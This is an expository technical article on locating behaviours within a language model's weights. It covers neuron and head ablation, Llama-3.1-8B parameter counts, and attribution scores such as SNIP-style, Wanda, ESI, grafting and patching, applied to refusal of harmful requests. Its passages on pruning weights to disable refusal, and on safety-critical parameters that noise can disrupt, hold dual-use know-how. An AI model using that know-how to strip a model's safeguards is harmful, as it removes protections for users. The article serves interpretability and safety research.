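# Localising a behaviour to a small fraction of a language model's parameters

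## What it takes to break an attention head or an MLP neuron

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training sets the weights, and nobody chooses what each one does. Localising a behaviour means finding which weights it depends on. Researchers change or delete some of the weights, run the model again and see what it can no longer do, much as neurologists infer what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose when an injury destroys it.

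Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that deleting roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduces its ability to comply with harmful requests and leaves most other abilities in place. This result could have three explanations. The behaviour might be located in a small part of the model that does nothing else. It might depend on a small bottleneck, even though most of the computation behind it happens elsewhere. Or the model might have real parts whose boundaries don't match the units researchers use to divide it. To weigh these explanations, we need to know what a single weight does and how many weights must be deleted to disable the model's smallest working pieces.

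### The parts of a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector passes through a stack of blocks (32 in this model), and each block computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two additions that a block makes as

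$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each one. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Since each component only adds to the stream, deleting a component takes one term out of a sum, and the later blocks compute with whatever remains.

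Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads working in parallel and four weight matrices. The query and key projections (W_Q and W_K) determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The value projection (W_V, or v_proj in code) computes what a token passes on to the tokens that draw on it. The output projection (W_O, or o_proj) adds the heads' results to the residual stream.

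The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Its three matrices are the gate projection (W_gate, gate_proj), the up projection (up_proj) and the down projection (down_proj). Together they define thousands of hidden units, called neurons, in each block.

### Silencing one neuron

For a token whose normalised vector is $x$, the MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

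The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Shazeer introduced this design, called SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), replacing the older two-matrix MLP with a three-matrix one. *Prox* (2026) describes it as still the most widely adopted variant of its family, used in models including Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral.

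The formula is easier to work with as a sum over neurons. Call row $j$ of the gate projection $g_j$, row $j$ of the up projection $u_j$, and column $j$ of the down projection $d_j$. Then

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)\,d_j.$$

Each term is one neuron. It consists of three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream is wide, which is also how Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it. (Shazeer and *Prox* write $x$ on the left of the matrices, so what is a row here is a column in their notation.)

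Suppose that for some token $g_j \cdot x = 4$ and $u_j \cdot x = 3$. SiLU(4) is about 3.93, so the neuron adds $3.93 \times 3 \approx 11.8$ times the vector $d_j$ to the stream. Setting every weight in row $g_j$ to zero makes the first dot product 0 for every $x$, and because SiLU(0) is 0, the neuron then adds nothing. Zeroing $u_j$ has the same effect because it makes the other factor 0. Zeroing $d_j$ leaves the activation at 11.8 but multiplies it by a vector of zeros. All three changes produce models with identical outputs on every prompt.

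So removing a neuron takes only a third of its weights, those in any one of its three projections. This makes studies harder to compare. Two masks (lists of the weights an intervention selects) can delete exactly the same neurons but share no weights, if one mask covers the gate projection and the other covers the down projection.

The equivalence depends on the projections having no bias terms and on SiLU being zero at zero. If the gate branch had a bias $b$, zeroing the gate row would set the gate to SiLU($b$) instead of zero. In the original gated linear unit, which Shazeer also tests, the gate is a plain sigmoid, so zeroing the gate row would set the gate to $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and leave the neuron partly active.

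It also holds only for complete deletion. Halving $u_j$ or $d_j$ halves the neuron's contribution on every input, but halving $g_j$ changes the contribution by an amount that depends on the input, because SiLU is nonlinear. Similarly, reversing the sign of $u_j$ only reverses the sign of the contribution, while reversing $g_j$ makes the neuron active on different inputs. The token above now gets SiLU(−4) × 3, about −0.2, and tokens that used to leave the neuron nearly inactive now activate it.

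### Silencing one attention head

For the token at position $i$, head $h$ adds

$$W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h\, x_j$$

to the stream. Here $W_V^h$ is the head's block of rows in the value projection and $W_O^h$ its block of columns in the output projection. The numbers $A^h_{ij}$ are the attention weights, which say what share token $i$ takes from each token $j$. They are positive and add up to one, and the head computes them by multiplying queries with keys and applying the softmax function.

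Setting either $W_V^h$ or $W_O^h$ to zero completely removes the head's effect. If $W_V^h$ is zero, every value vector is zero, so their weighted average is zero whatever the attention weights are. If $W_O^h$ is zero, the head still gathers information from the tokens, but its output is zero.

Zeroing a head's query or key weights makes every query-key product zero, so the softmax splits attention evenly. The head then writes a plain average over the current token and all earlier ones into the stream. It can no longer select between tokens, but it still writes to the stream, and the average may do some damage of its own. Zeroing query weights to see whether a behaviour fails is therefore a rather different experiment from zeroing value weights.

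Llama-3.1-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Zeroing one block of the value projection therefore disables four query heads, whereas zeroing one block of the output projection disables only one. The two blocks contain the same number of weights, so deleting weights from the value projection disables four times as many heads per weight. This difference comes from the architecture and would exist even if training had concentrated nothing in the value projection.

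### Three things called a gate

The gate projection, a weight matrix in every MLP block, can scale a neuron's output as well as switch it on or off. For positive inputs, SiLU keeps growing as its input grows, a property that *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls an open positive tail. Raising $g_j \cdot x$ from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the neuron's contribution. For large positive values, SiLU($z$) is almost $z$, so the neuron computes close to $(g_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot x)$, in which the gate and up rows are interchangeable. For negative inputs, SiLU dips slightly below zero before it flattens out, and Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which these small negative values matter.

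The name "gate" doesn't come with a theory of why gated designs work, so it isn't evidence that the matrix has a supervisory role. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence"; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood.

A behavioural gate is any component that switches a behaviour on or off depending on the input. Orgad and colleagues use the word in this sense when they describe refusal as a gate in front of capabilities that stay intact. Such a gate might consist of attention heads, MLP neurons or both. Its weights need not belong to a gate projection, and most neurons' gate rows have no particular connection with switching a whole behaviour.

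The third sense of "gate" comes from work on pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. Some methods multiply each head, neuron or weight by an extra number between 0 and 1, and train these numbers to find out what the model can do without. Papers often call these numbers gates too, although the experimenter adds them and they aren't part of the original model. Together they form a learned mask, so we call them a "mask" below and never use "gate" in this sense.

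Papers also use "value" for parts of the MLP, where it has nothing to do with attention's value projection. Zhang and colleagues call the columns of the down projection "value weights", following an older picture of the MLP as a store of keys and values, and *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) calls the up projection's output a "value branch".

### How much of the model is 0.0005%?

According to a configuration file on Hugging Face, Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream 4,096 wide and 32 layers, each with 14,336 neurons, 32 query heads and 8 value heads of size 128. The file also lists SiLU as the activation and no biases in attention or the MLP, so the zeroing arguments above apply exactly to this model. A second file there, for a model with the same layer dimensions, lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and separate input and output embedding matrices (the tables that turn tokens into vectors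 and vectors back into token scores). Together, the two files imply 8,030,261,248 weights, which is consistent with the 8 billion on Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*.

| Matrix | Shape | Weights per layer | Share of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 6.7% |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 1.7% |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 1.7% |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 6.7% |
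| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 23.4% |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | 23.4% |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 23.4% |

The embeddings make up nearly all of the remaining 13%. Gate projections hold fourteen times as many weights as value projections, so a method that picked weights at random would pick gate weights fourteen times as often as value weights. Any claim that a behaviour sits mostly in one kind of matrix should be checked against these base rates.

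One row of a gate projection has 4,096 weights, about 0.00005% of the model, and zeroing it removes one of 458,752 neurons. One value head has 128 rows of 4,096 weights, or 524,288 in total, which is 0.0065% of the model. Silencing a group of heads completely by zeroing its value and output weights requires zeroing at least that many weights. Each of the 128 channels in a head runs through one row of the value block and then one column of the output block, so closing a channel requires zeroing either the row or the column, each of which has 4,096 weights.

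In a model with 8.03 billion parameters, 0.0005% is about 40,000 weights. That is enough to delete ten of the model's nearly half a million neurons by removing one gate row for each. It is also about a thirteenth of the weights in one value head, so a cut of this size can't completely remove even one attention head.

In practice, though, the deleted weights are usually scattered rather than concentrated in ten rows. Orgad and colleagues, like most who work at this scale, give every weight an attribution score, which estimates how much the weight contributes to the behaviour, and choose the highest-scoring weights from all seven matrices. Nothing in this procedure makes the chosen weights line up. The seven matrices have about 1.38 million rows in total, so if 40,000 deletions are spread as thinly as possible, about one row in 34 loses a single weight and the rest lose none.

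Removing one weight does much less damage than removing a whole row. If the weight in column $k$ of $g_j$ is set to zero, the dot product $g_j \cdot x$ loses the one term that involved entry $k$ of the stream and keeps the other 4,095. The neuron still works but activates on slightly different inputs. Removing individual weights this way breaks a behaviour only if the missing terms are unusually large on the relevant prompts, or if many small shifts add up in the same direction. Describing an intervention as "ten gate rows" therefore gives the number of weights removed but little information about how they are arranged.

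### What a small number can and can't establish

A set of weights is necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour, sufficient if adding it installs the behaviour, and specific if changing it leaves other behaviours unchanged. A module must meet a higher standard. It is a part of the network that does one job wherever that job is needed, and that can be changed without affecting other jobs. Counting how few weights break a behaviour gives evidence about necessity, but not about sufficiency, specificity or whether the weights form a module.

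The size of the smallest cut that breaks a behaviour is only a lower bound on the number of weights the behaviour needs, and possibly a very loose one. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate vector responds when the next token is likely to be a verb, and whose up and down vectors both point in the direction for the word "review". When a verb is due and "review" is already a candidate, the neuron strengthens that candidate. If some behaviour of the model depends on this, deleting the 4,096 weights of the gate row abolishes it, so the gate row is necessary. But the row contains nothing about "review". If it alone were copied into another model (known as grafting), it would control when a neuron activates, but that neuron would write something else. The behaviour also needs the neuron's other 8,192 weights, the earlier layers that put "verb" and "review" into the stream,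 and the later layers that use the result.

Orgad and colleagues claim "necessity but not sufficiency" for their weights, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses. Hardly any small set could pass that test of sufficiency, since producing any sentence takes most of the network. Grafting is an easier test because the receiving model supplies grammar and general knowledge, but the result then depends on that model. Zhang and colleagues divide the field's methods along similar lines in their survey: ablation, which zeroes a component and measures the drop in performance, tests for necessity, while the search for circuits (connected subnetworks that carry out a task) aims to find a minimal set that suffices.

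A parameter can easily be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Mengxia Yu and others on "super weights", single weights whose removal can wreck a model's general functioning. Such a weight is necessary for harmful answers, but also for arithmetic and French, so it would be wrong to say that harmful answers are stored there. Showing specificity therefore also requires testing what else the model can still do after the removal, and the evidence covers only the abilities tested.

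A behaviour can also have real structure in the network without depending on any small set of weights. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the behaviour alone, deleting one group changes nothing, so a search for weights whose removal breaks the behaviour will fail unless it finds both groups at once. The number of weights that must be removed to break a behaviour therefore doesn't prove whether the behaviour is compact or spread diffusely through the network.

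The last clause in the definition of a module, that its weights do a job wherever the job is needed, has to be tested on other tasks, because removing weights on the original task can't confirm it. If the clause holds, weights found on one task should matter on every other task that requires the same job, including tasks that weren't used in the search.

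## How a behaviour is attributed to particular weights

The most direct way to find out whether a behaviour depends on a weight is to delete the weight and run the model again. This is impractical for every weight in a model with eight billion of them. Even testing whole neurons one by one is slow. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed about five and a half days on three graphics cards to do it for Llama-3.1-8B. So researchers usually compute a rough attribution score for every weight at once, then intervene only on the weights that score highest.

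Most of these scores multiply the slope of some measure of the behaviour with respect to the weight by the distance the weight is assumed to move. Studies choose different measures and distances, which is one reason they can disagree about where a behaviour is located.

### Estimating the effect of deleting a weight

Orgad and colleagues measure harmful behaviour with a loss, $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, where the response is a harmful answer. The loss is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. Its gradient, $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial W$, is the slope of the loss as one weight $W$ changes. If the weight moves by a small amount $\Delta W$, then

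$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \Delta W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}.$$

Deleting the weight moves it from $W$ to zero, so $\Delta W = -W$ and the estimated change in the loss is $-W\,\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial W$. The attribution score is the same product without the minus sign:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}.$$

A negative score means deleting the weight would raise the loss, so the weight helps the model produce the harmful answer. A positive score means the weight works against that answer. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the model's weights. Orgad and colleagues adapted the formula from SNIP, a method for making networks smaller that Lee, Ajanthan and Torr published in 2019.

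The sign of a weight's score matters for localising a behaviour, but not for shrinking a network, where any weight with a large effect is worth keeping. Orgad and colleagues prune only weights with negative scores. They found that pruning weights with positive scores makes the model more harmful, and they do this deliberately when they want to disable refusal.

The choice of text determines which behaviour the scores describe. Orgad and colleagues take 412 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, collect answers from a copy of the model whose refusals they have disabled, and average the scores over these pairs. An average near zero can therefore mean either that the weight never matters or that it helps with some answers as much as it hinders others. The scores also worked better on plain text than on text with the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. The researchers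 suspect that the markers would have led the method to select weights that merely process them.

### Sparing the weights that ordinary tasks need

A weight that helps the model write English also helps it write a harmful answer in English, so it gets a negative score as well. To filter out such weights, Orgad and colleagues compute a second set of scores on 412 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. Here they use absolute values, because they want to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary text, whichever way it pushes. They then take the fraction $q$ of weights that most support harmful answers, take the fraction $p$ that matter most for ordinary text, and prune the weights that are in the harmful set but not in the ordinary one:

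$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{ordinary}}(p).$$

Consider a model with only four weights, and let $q$ be a half and $p$ a quarter. The numbers are invented.

| Weight | Value | Harmful gradient | Harmful score | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary score (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.60 | −0.6 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.72 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
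| D | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

B and A have the most negative harmful scores, so they are the two candidates. B also has the highest ordinary score, so the procedure keeps it and prunes only A. Pruning A should raise the harmful loss by about 0.40 and change the ordinary loss by only about 0.05. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, a rise of 0.40 makes the harmful answer about 0.67 times as likely as before ($e^{-0.40}$).

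Without the signs, the candidates would have been C and B. The procedure would again have kept B but pruned C, which would have lowered the harmful loss by 0.72 and made the harmful answer about twice as likely. D has the steepest harmful gradient of the four but a low score, because it is already close to zero and deleting it hardly changes its value.

The example also shows a drawback of the method. B matters most for the harmful answer, but it stays in the model. The final mask therefore omits weights that harmful answers depend on if they also matter much for anything in the Alpaca sample. The omitted share seems to be large in Llama-3.1-8B, for which Orgad and colleagues set $q$ to 0.004% and $p$ to 0.07%. If the share finally pruned falls in the range they report across their models, 0.0005% to 0.001%, the subtraction removed about 70% of the candidates or more, whereas a random set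 of candidates would have lost about 0.07%. That would mean that most of the weights that contribute most to harmful answers also matter for ordinary text.

Orgad and colleagues choose $p$ and $q$ by trying different values on held-out data. Among the settings that bring the average harmfulness score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they keep the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. If no setting gets that low, they take the least harmful one that lowers trivia accuracy by no more than a tenth. Good trivia scores after pruning are therefore partly a result of this selection, so scores on benchmarks not used in it are better evidence that the pruning was specific.

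The pruned weights might also matter only because they are large. The score multiplies by $W$, so it favours large weights, and deleting large weights could damage a model whatever they do. As a control, Orgad and colleagues prune a random set of weights, none of which the method chose. This set has the same number of weights in every matrix of every layer as the pruned set, and nearly the same distribution of sizes. If the behaviour remains after the control weights are pruned, size alone can't explain the effect. The control doesn't match how many of the pruned weights fall in the same row or neuron, because that arrangement is part of what the researchers want to test.

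### Weight size times input size

Wanda, a pruning method by Mingjie Sun and others, needs no gradient. Suppose a weight $W_{ik}$ multiplies entry $k$ of a matrix's input and adds the result to entry $i$ of its output. Deleting the weight changes that output by $W_{ik}x_k$ for each token. Taking the square root of the summed squares over all tokens gives

$$|W_{ik}| \cdot \lVert x_k \rVert,$$

where $\lVert x_k \rVert$ is the norm of the $k$-th input entry over the sample of text. A weight of 0.5 on an entry with norm 8 scores 4, and a weight of 2 on an entry with norm 1 scores only 2.

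For a single deletion, the score is the exact size of the change in the matrix's own output. It doesn't measure how that change affects the rest of the model, which may amplify it, cancel it or be unaffected by it. The score also has no sign, so it can't distinguish weights that support a behaviour from weights that suppress it.

The behaviour affects the score only through the input norms, which limits what the score can show about particular matrices. The gate and up projections of a block take the same input vectors, so their weights in column $k$ have the same input norm on both harmful and ordinary text. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from the sizes of the weights, which don't depend on the text. The query, key and value projections of a block also share their inputs, so the same limit applies to them.

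### Expected Safety Impact

Fine-tuning a model rarely sets its weights to zero. It moves most of them by small amounts, and a score built around deletion may miss the weights for which small movements matter. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, propose a score for this case, the Expected Safety Impact (ESI):

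$$\text{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, and $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is a standard deviation that approximates how far the weight is likely to move. $S$ is the expected safety of the model's answers to harmful prompts. To estimate $S$, the researchers have the model answer prompts from AdvBench. A second language model, the judge (Llama-Guard-3-8B in the main experiments), returns the probability that each answer is safe, and the researchers average these probabilities.

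The difference from a loss on fixed answers is that $S$ depends on what the model itself writes. This creates a technical problem. The model writes by picking one token at a time, and a pick has no slope: a slight change to a weight either leaves the token as it was or replaces it with another. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each picked token with a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary,

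$$\tilde{y} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l + g}{\tau}\right),$$

where $l$ is the model's list of token scores, $g$ is random noise that imitates sampling, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a low temperature nearly all of the blend is a single token, but it still changes smoothly with the weights. Since the model and the judge may use different vocabularies, a table of zeros and ones connects each token to the identical token in the judge's vocabulary, and any token without an identical partner drops out. The gradient can then run from the judge's verdict back through the blended answer to every weight of the model.

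The main assumption is in the factor $\sigma$. Qi and colleagues point out that a plain gradient score treats all weights as if they moved equally far, and that $|W\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W|$ treats them as if they moved in proportion to their size. They object that weights in different layers and modules have different distributions, and use the standard deviation to account for this. But a single weight in a finished model has no standard deviation, so $\sigma$ has to be computed from a group of weights. If the group is a whole matrix, every weight in it has the same $\sigma$, so the ranking within the matrix is by plain gradient, and $\sigma$ only affects how its weights compare with those in other matrices.

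If two weights of 0.01 and 0.04 in a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02 both have a gradient of 0.3, a deletion score gives them 0.003 and 0.012, whereas ESI gives both 0.006. Which score is better depends on what will happen to the weights. Fine-tuning might well move both equally far, but the spread of weights in a finished model is at best indirect evidence of how far further training will move them.

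To test the ranking, Qi and colleagues add random noise to the top-scoring weights and count how often the model complies with harmful requests. It complies more often when the noise is added to weights selected using ESI than to those selected using SNIP or Wanda. But noise makes small changes to weights, similar to those ESI is based on, so the test doesn't show that ESI is also better for choosing weights to delete. ESI is also an absolute value, so a weight can score highly whether it makes answers safer or less safe.

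### Learning a mask for grafting

All of the scores above rate each weight separately. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, instead train a mask as a whole. They start with a pretrained model, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and a version of it fine-tuned on a task such as classifying film reviews, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. A mask $\gamma$ assigns a 1 or a 0 to every weight, and the grafted model is

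$$\theta(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Weights marked 1 in a binary mask take their fine-tuned value, and all others keep their pretrained value. The aim is to find a mask with very few ones that still gives the resulting "grafted" model a low loss on the task.

An obvious choice would be the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning, but Panigrahi and colleagues found that this works poorly when the mask is very small. They use these weights only as a starting mask, $\gamma_{\text{base}}$, and let gradient descent correct it. Since gradient descent can't flip a 0 to a 1 in small steps, they give each weight an adjustable number $S_i$ and squeeze it between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid:

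$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}} \odot (1-\sigma(S)) + (1-\gamma_{\text{base}}) \odot \sigma(S).$$

At the start, the sigmoid $\sigma(S)$ is close to zero everywhere, so the mask is almost exactly $\gamma_{\text{base}}$. Raising $S_i$ moves the mask's entry for weight $i$ towards the opposite of its starting value, which adds the weight to the mask or removes it. In the main experiments, on the model RoBERTa-base, the starting mask contains one weight in 100,000. Training runs for only 100 steps to keep the mask small, and the final mask covers at most 0.01% of the model, or fewer than 8,500 weights.

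This method is closer to the attribution scores than it looks. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to $S_i$ is, up to its sign,

$$(\theta_{\text{ft},i} - \theta_{\text{pre},i}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} \cdot \sigma(S_i)\,(1-\sigma(S_i)).$$

If every $S_i$ starts at the same value, the last factor is the same for all weights. The first step therefore again depends on a distance multiplied by a gradient, but here the distance is how far fine-tuning moved the weight. Unlike a one-off ranking, the later steps can correct for redundancy between weights. After each step, the gradient is that of a model with a slightly different mask, so a weight that became redundant when another joined the mask can lose its place.

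Grafting also differs from the search for "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can match the whole model when retrained with all other weights set to zero. A graft leaves the other weights at their pretrained values and needs no retraining, so the result describes the fine-tuned model itself rather than what a part of it could learn. A graft can locate only the changes between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. If pretraining had already built most of a skill, the mask will contain only what fine-tuning changed.

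### Patching weights and patching activations

Sun and colleagues also copy weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model, but one component at a time, and measure how much of the behaviour each one restores. They call this weight patching, by analogy with the older method of activation patching.

Activation patching changes what a component computes during a single run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) formally sets out the standard form, in which the experimenter runs the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour but overwrites one component's activation with its activation on a reference prompt. If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reference is "The capital of Italy is", the experimenter might measure the effect as the fall in the probability of "Paris". Many studies instead put an activation from the original prompt into a run on the reference prompt.

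Sun and colleagues adapt activation patching so that it can be compared directly with weight patching. They keep the prompt fixed and take the activation from the instruction-tuned model instead of from another prompt. The base model then receives the tuned model's output for one component. In weight patching, it receives the tuned model's weights for that component instead, and the component computes its output from the base model's activations.

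Suppose that instruction tuning changed one early neuron so that it writes a signal for "answer in capitals" into the residual stream. A later attention head, which tuning didn't change, carries the signal to the end of the prompt. Patching the head's activation from the tuned model into the base model restores the signal, because the neuron had already written it during the tuned model's run. Patching the head's weights does nothing, because they are the same in both models. Patching the neuron's weights restores the signal, and the base model's own head then passes it on. So activation patching can select components that only relay a signal, while weight patching selects components whose own weight changes affect the behaviour.

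The measure of success is internal. Sun and colleagues run the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, and average the difference between the two residual streams at a fixed position. This gives a direction $v$ in the stream for each layer. They choose the layer at which adding $v$ to the base model does most to restore the instructed behaviour. $F$ is the similarity between the stream at that point and $v$, and the effect of patching component $c$ is

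$$E(c) = \text{average of}\ \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ patched}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}.$$

An effect of 1 would mean that this component alone closes the whole gap between the models. The procedure needs a reliable direction, and Sun and colleagues found one for only six of the instruction types in their benchmark. A component could also change the model's answers without moving the stream along $v$, and the score would not reflect that change.

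For a neuron, they patch the gate row, up row and down column together, because replacing only one would mix parts of two different neurons. For a head, they patch only the query and output weights, because heads with grouped queries share their key and value weights. This makes sense for testing single heads, but it means the head scores contain no information about the value projection, so low scores aren't evidence that the value projection is unimportant.

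Because exact patching is slow, Sun and colleagues also use a quick estimate,

$$\sum_{p \in c} \left(\theta_{\text{tuned},p} - \theta_{\text{base},p}\right) \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p},$$

divided by the same gap as before. In Llama-3.1-8B it takes about five seconds for all the neurons. Its top 1,000 neurons include about 53% of the top 1,000 from exact patching, compared with 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 13-billion-parameter one. For heads, about two-thirds of the top 20 agree in all three. This is good enough for drawing up a list of candidates, but a neuron's absence from the list proves little.

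Kramár and colleagues studied attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations, and identified two main reasons why such estimates miss important components.

Saturation is one cause of error in linear estimates of a patch's effect. Suppose a head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, and a patch would reduce this to 27%. In a softmax between two tokens, this happens when the gap between their scores falls from 7 to −1. At 7 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0009, so the linear estimate of the change is $-8 \times 0.0009$, or less than one percentage point. The true change is 73 points. In tests on Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that the linear estimate had ranked far too low. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it.

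The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may raise the loss by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect part at −1.0, the component seems to have no effect. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results.

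The weight scores described above use the same kind of gradient, without either remedy. Deleting query or key weights affects the head's output through the softmax, while deleting value or output weights changes it in direct proportion. A plain gradient score is therefore more likely to overlook query and key weights than value weights, so a ranking that puts the value projection far above the query and key projections calls for caution.

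### Why totals can't choose between paired matrices

One possible way to find which matrix a behaviour depends on is to sum the signed scores, $W\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W$, over each matrix and compare the totals. This can't separate matrices that work in pairs, such as the up and down projections in a gated MLP. Their totals are equal whatever the behaviour, because multiplying one matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the model's output unchanged.

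Take a neuron with gate row $g$, up row $u$ and down column $d$. Let $x_t$ be the normalised vector at token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to what the MLP adds to the stream there. Define

$$c_t = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x_t)\,(u \cdot x_t)\,(d \cdot r_t).$$

The gradient for the up row is $\sum_t \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x_t)\,(d \cdot r_t)\,x_t$. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of $u$ and adding the products turns $x_t$ into $u \cdot x_t$, so the total is $\sum_t c_t$. The gradient for the down column is $\sum_t \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x_t)\,(u \cdot x_t)\,r_t$. Doing the same with the entries of $d$ turns $r_t$ into $d \cdot r_t$, so the total is again $\sum_t c_t$.

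The signed totals for $u$ and $d$ can also be shown to be equal without algebra. A row's total score is the rate at which the loss changes as the whole row is scaled up. Making $u$ 1% larger produces the same model as making $d$ 1% larger, so the two rates must be equal. This holds for every neuron, and therefore for whole layers and the whole model. If the down projection is reported to have a larger signed total than the up projection, there is an arithmetic mistake.

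The gate row is different, because it acts through SiLU. Write $a_t = g \cdot x_t$ for the gate input. The slope of SiLU is $\sigma(a) + a\,\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and working through the same steps gives

$$\sum_t c_t\,\big[1 + a_t\,(1-\sigma(a_t))\big].$$

The factor in brackets is about 1.24 at $a = 2$ and about −0.76 at $a = -2$. It peaks at about 1.28, falls towards 1 for large positive inputs, and is negative for inputs below about −1.28, where SiLU reaches its minimum. Suppose a neuron matters on two tokens, with $a = 2$ and $c = -0.5$ on the first and $a = -2$ and $c = -0.1$ on the second. The up row and the down column both total −0.60. The gate row totals $-0.5 \times 1.24 + 0.1 \times 0.76$, or about −0.54.

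This difference doesn't reflect what the neuron would lose, since deleting any one of its three parts removes its output entirely. The gate's total differs only because a linear approximation of SiLU is poor over such a long distance. When a neuron's gate inputs are all positive and its terms all have the same sign, this error alone makes the gate row score up to 28% higher than the other two parts. Adding the three parts' scores also counts roughly the same loss three times.

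The pair inside an attention head behaves like the up and down projections. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ don't depend on $W_V$ or $W_O$, so scaling the value block by 1% has the same effect as scaling the output block by 1%, and both blocks have the total

$$\sum_i r_i \cdot W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

where $r_i$ is now the gradient with respect to what the attention layer adds. (If the value projection has a bias, its score belongs on the value side of the equation.) With grouped queries, a value block's total equals the sum of the totals of the output blocks of all the heads it serves. Signed totals therefore can't show whether the value projection or the output projection "holds" a behaviour.

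In Llama-3.1-8B, the output projection has four times as many weights as the value projection, so the same total signed score gives the value projection an average per weight four times as large. A method that selects individual weights with extreme scores may then favour the value projection simply because it is smaller. The size of this effect depends on how the scores are distributed, which can't be determined from the totals.

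Absolute scores can also distinguish an up row from its matching down column when their signed scores have the same sum. If the weights of the row score +0.7 and −1.3 and those of the column score −0.3 and −0.3, both add up to −0.6, but the absolute totals are 2.0 and 0.6. Inside an attention head, however, absolute scores depend on an arbitrary choice of basis for the head's 128 channels. Replacing $W_V$ with $RW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix, mixes the channels without changing what the head computes.

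The scores of single weights can change a lot when this happens. For example, suppose two value weights, 1 and 0, read the same input entry and write to different channels of the head, with gradients of −0.6 and 1.0. Their scores are −0.6 and 0. Rotating the two channels by 45 degrees turns the weights into 0.71 and 0.71 and the gradients into −1.13 and 0.28, so the scores become −0.8 and +0.2. The signed total is still −0.6, but the absolute total has risen from 0.6 to 1.0, and the second weight's score is no longer zero. Training may be more likely to produce some of these versions than others, since common optimisers adjust each weight separately, but the head computes the same function in all of them. A count of the value weights in a mask therefore depends partly on which version training produced.

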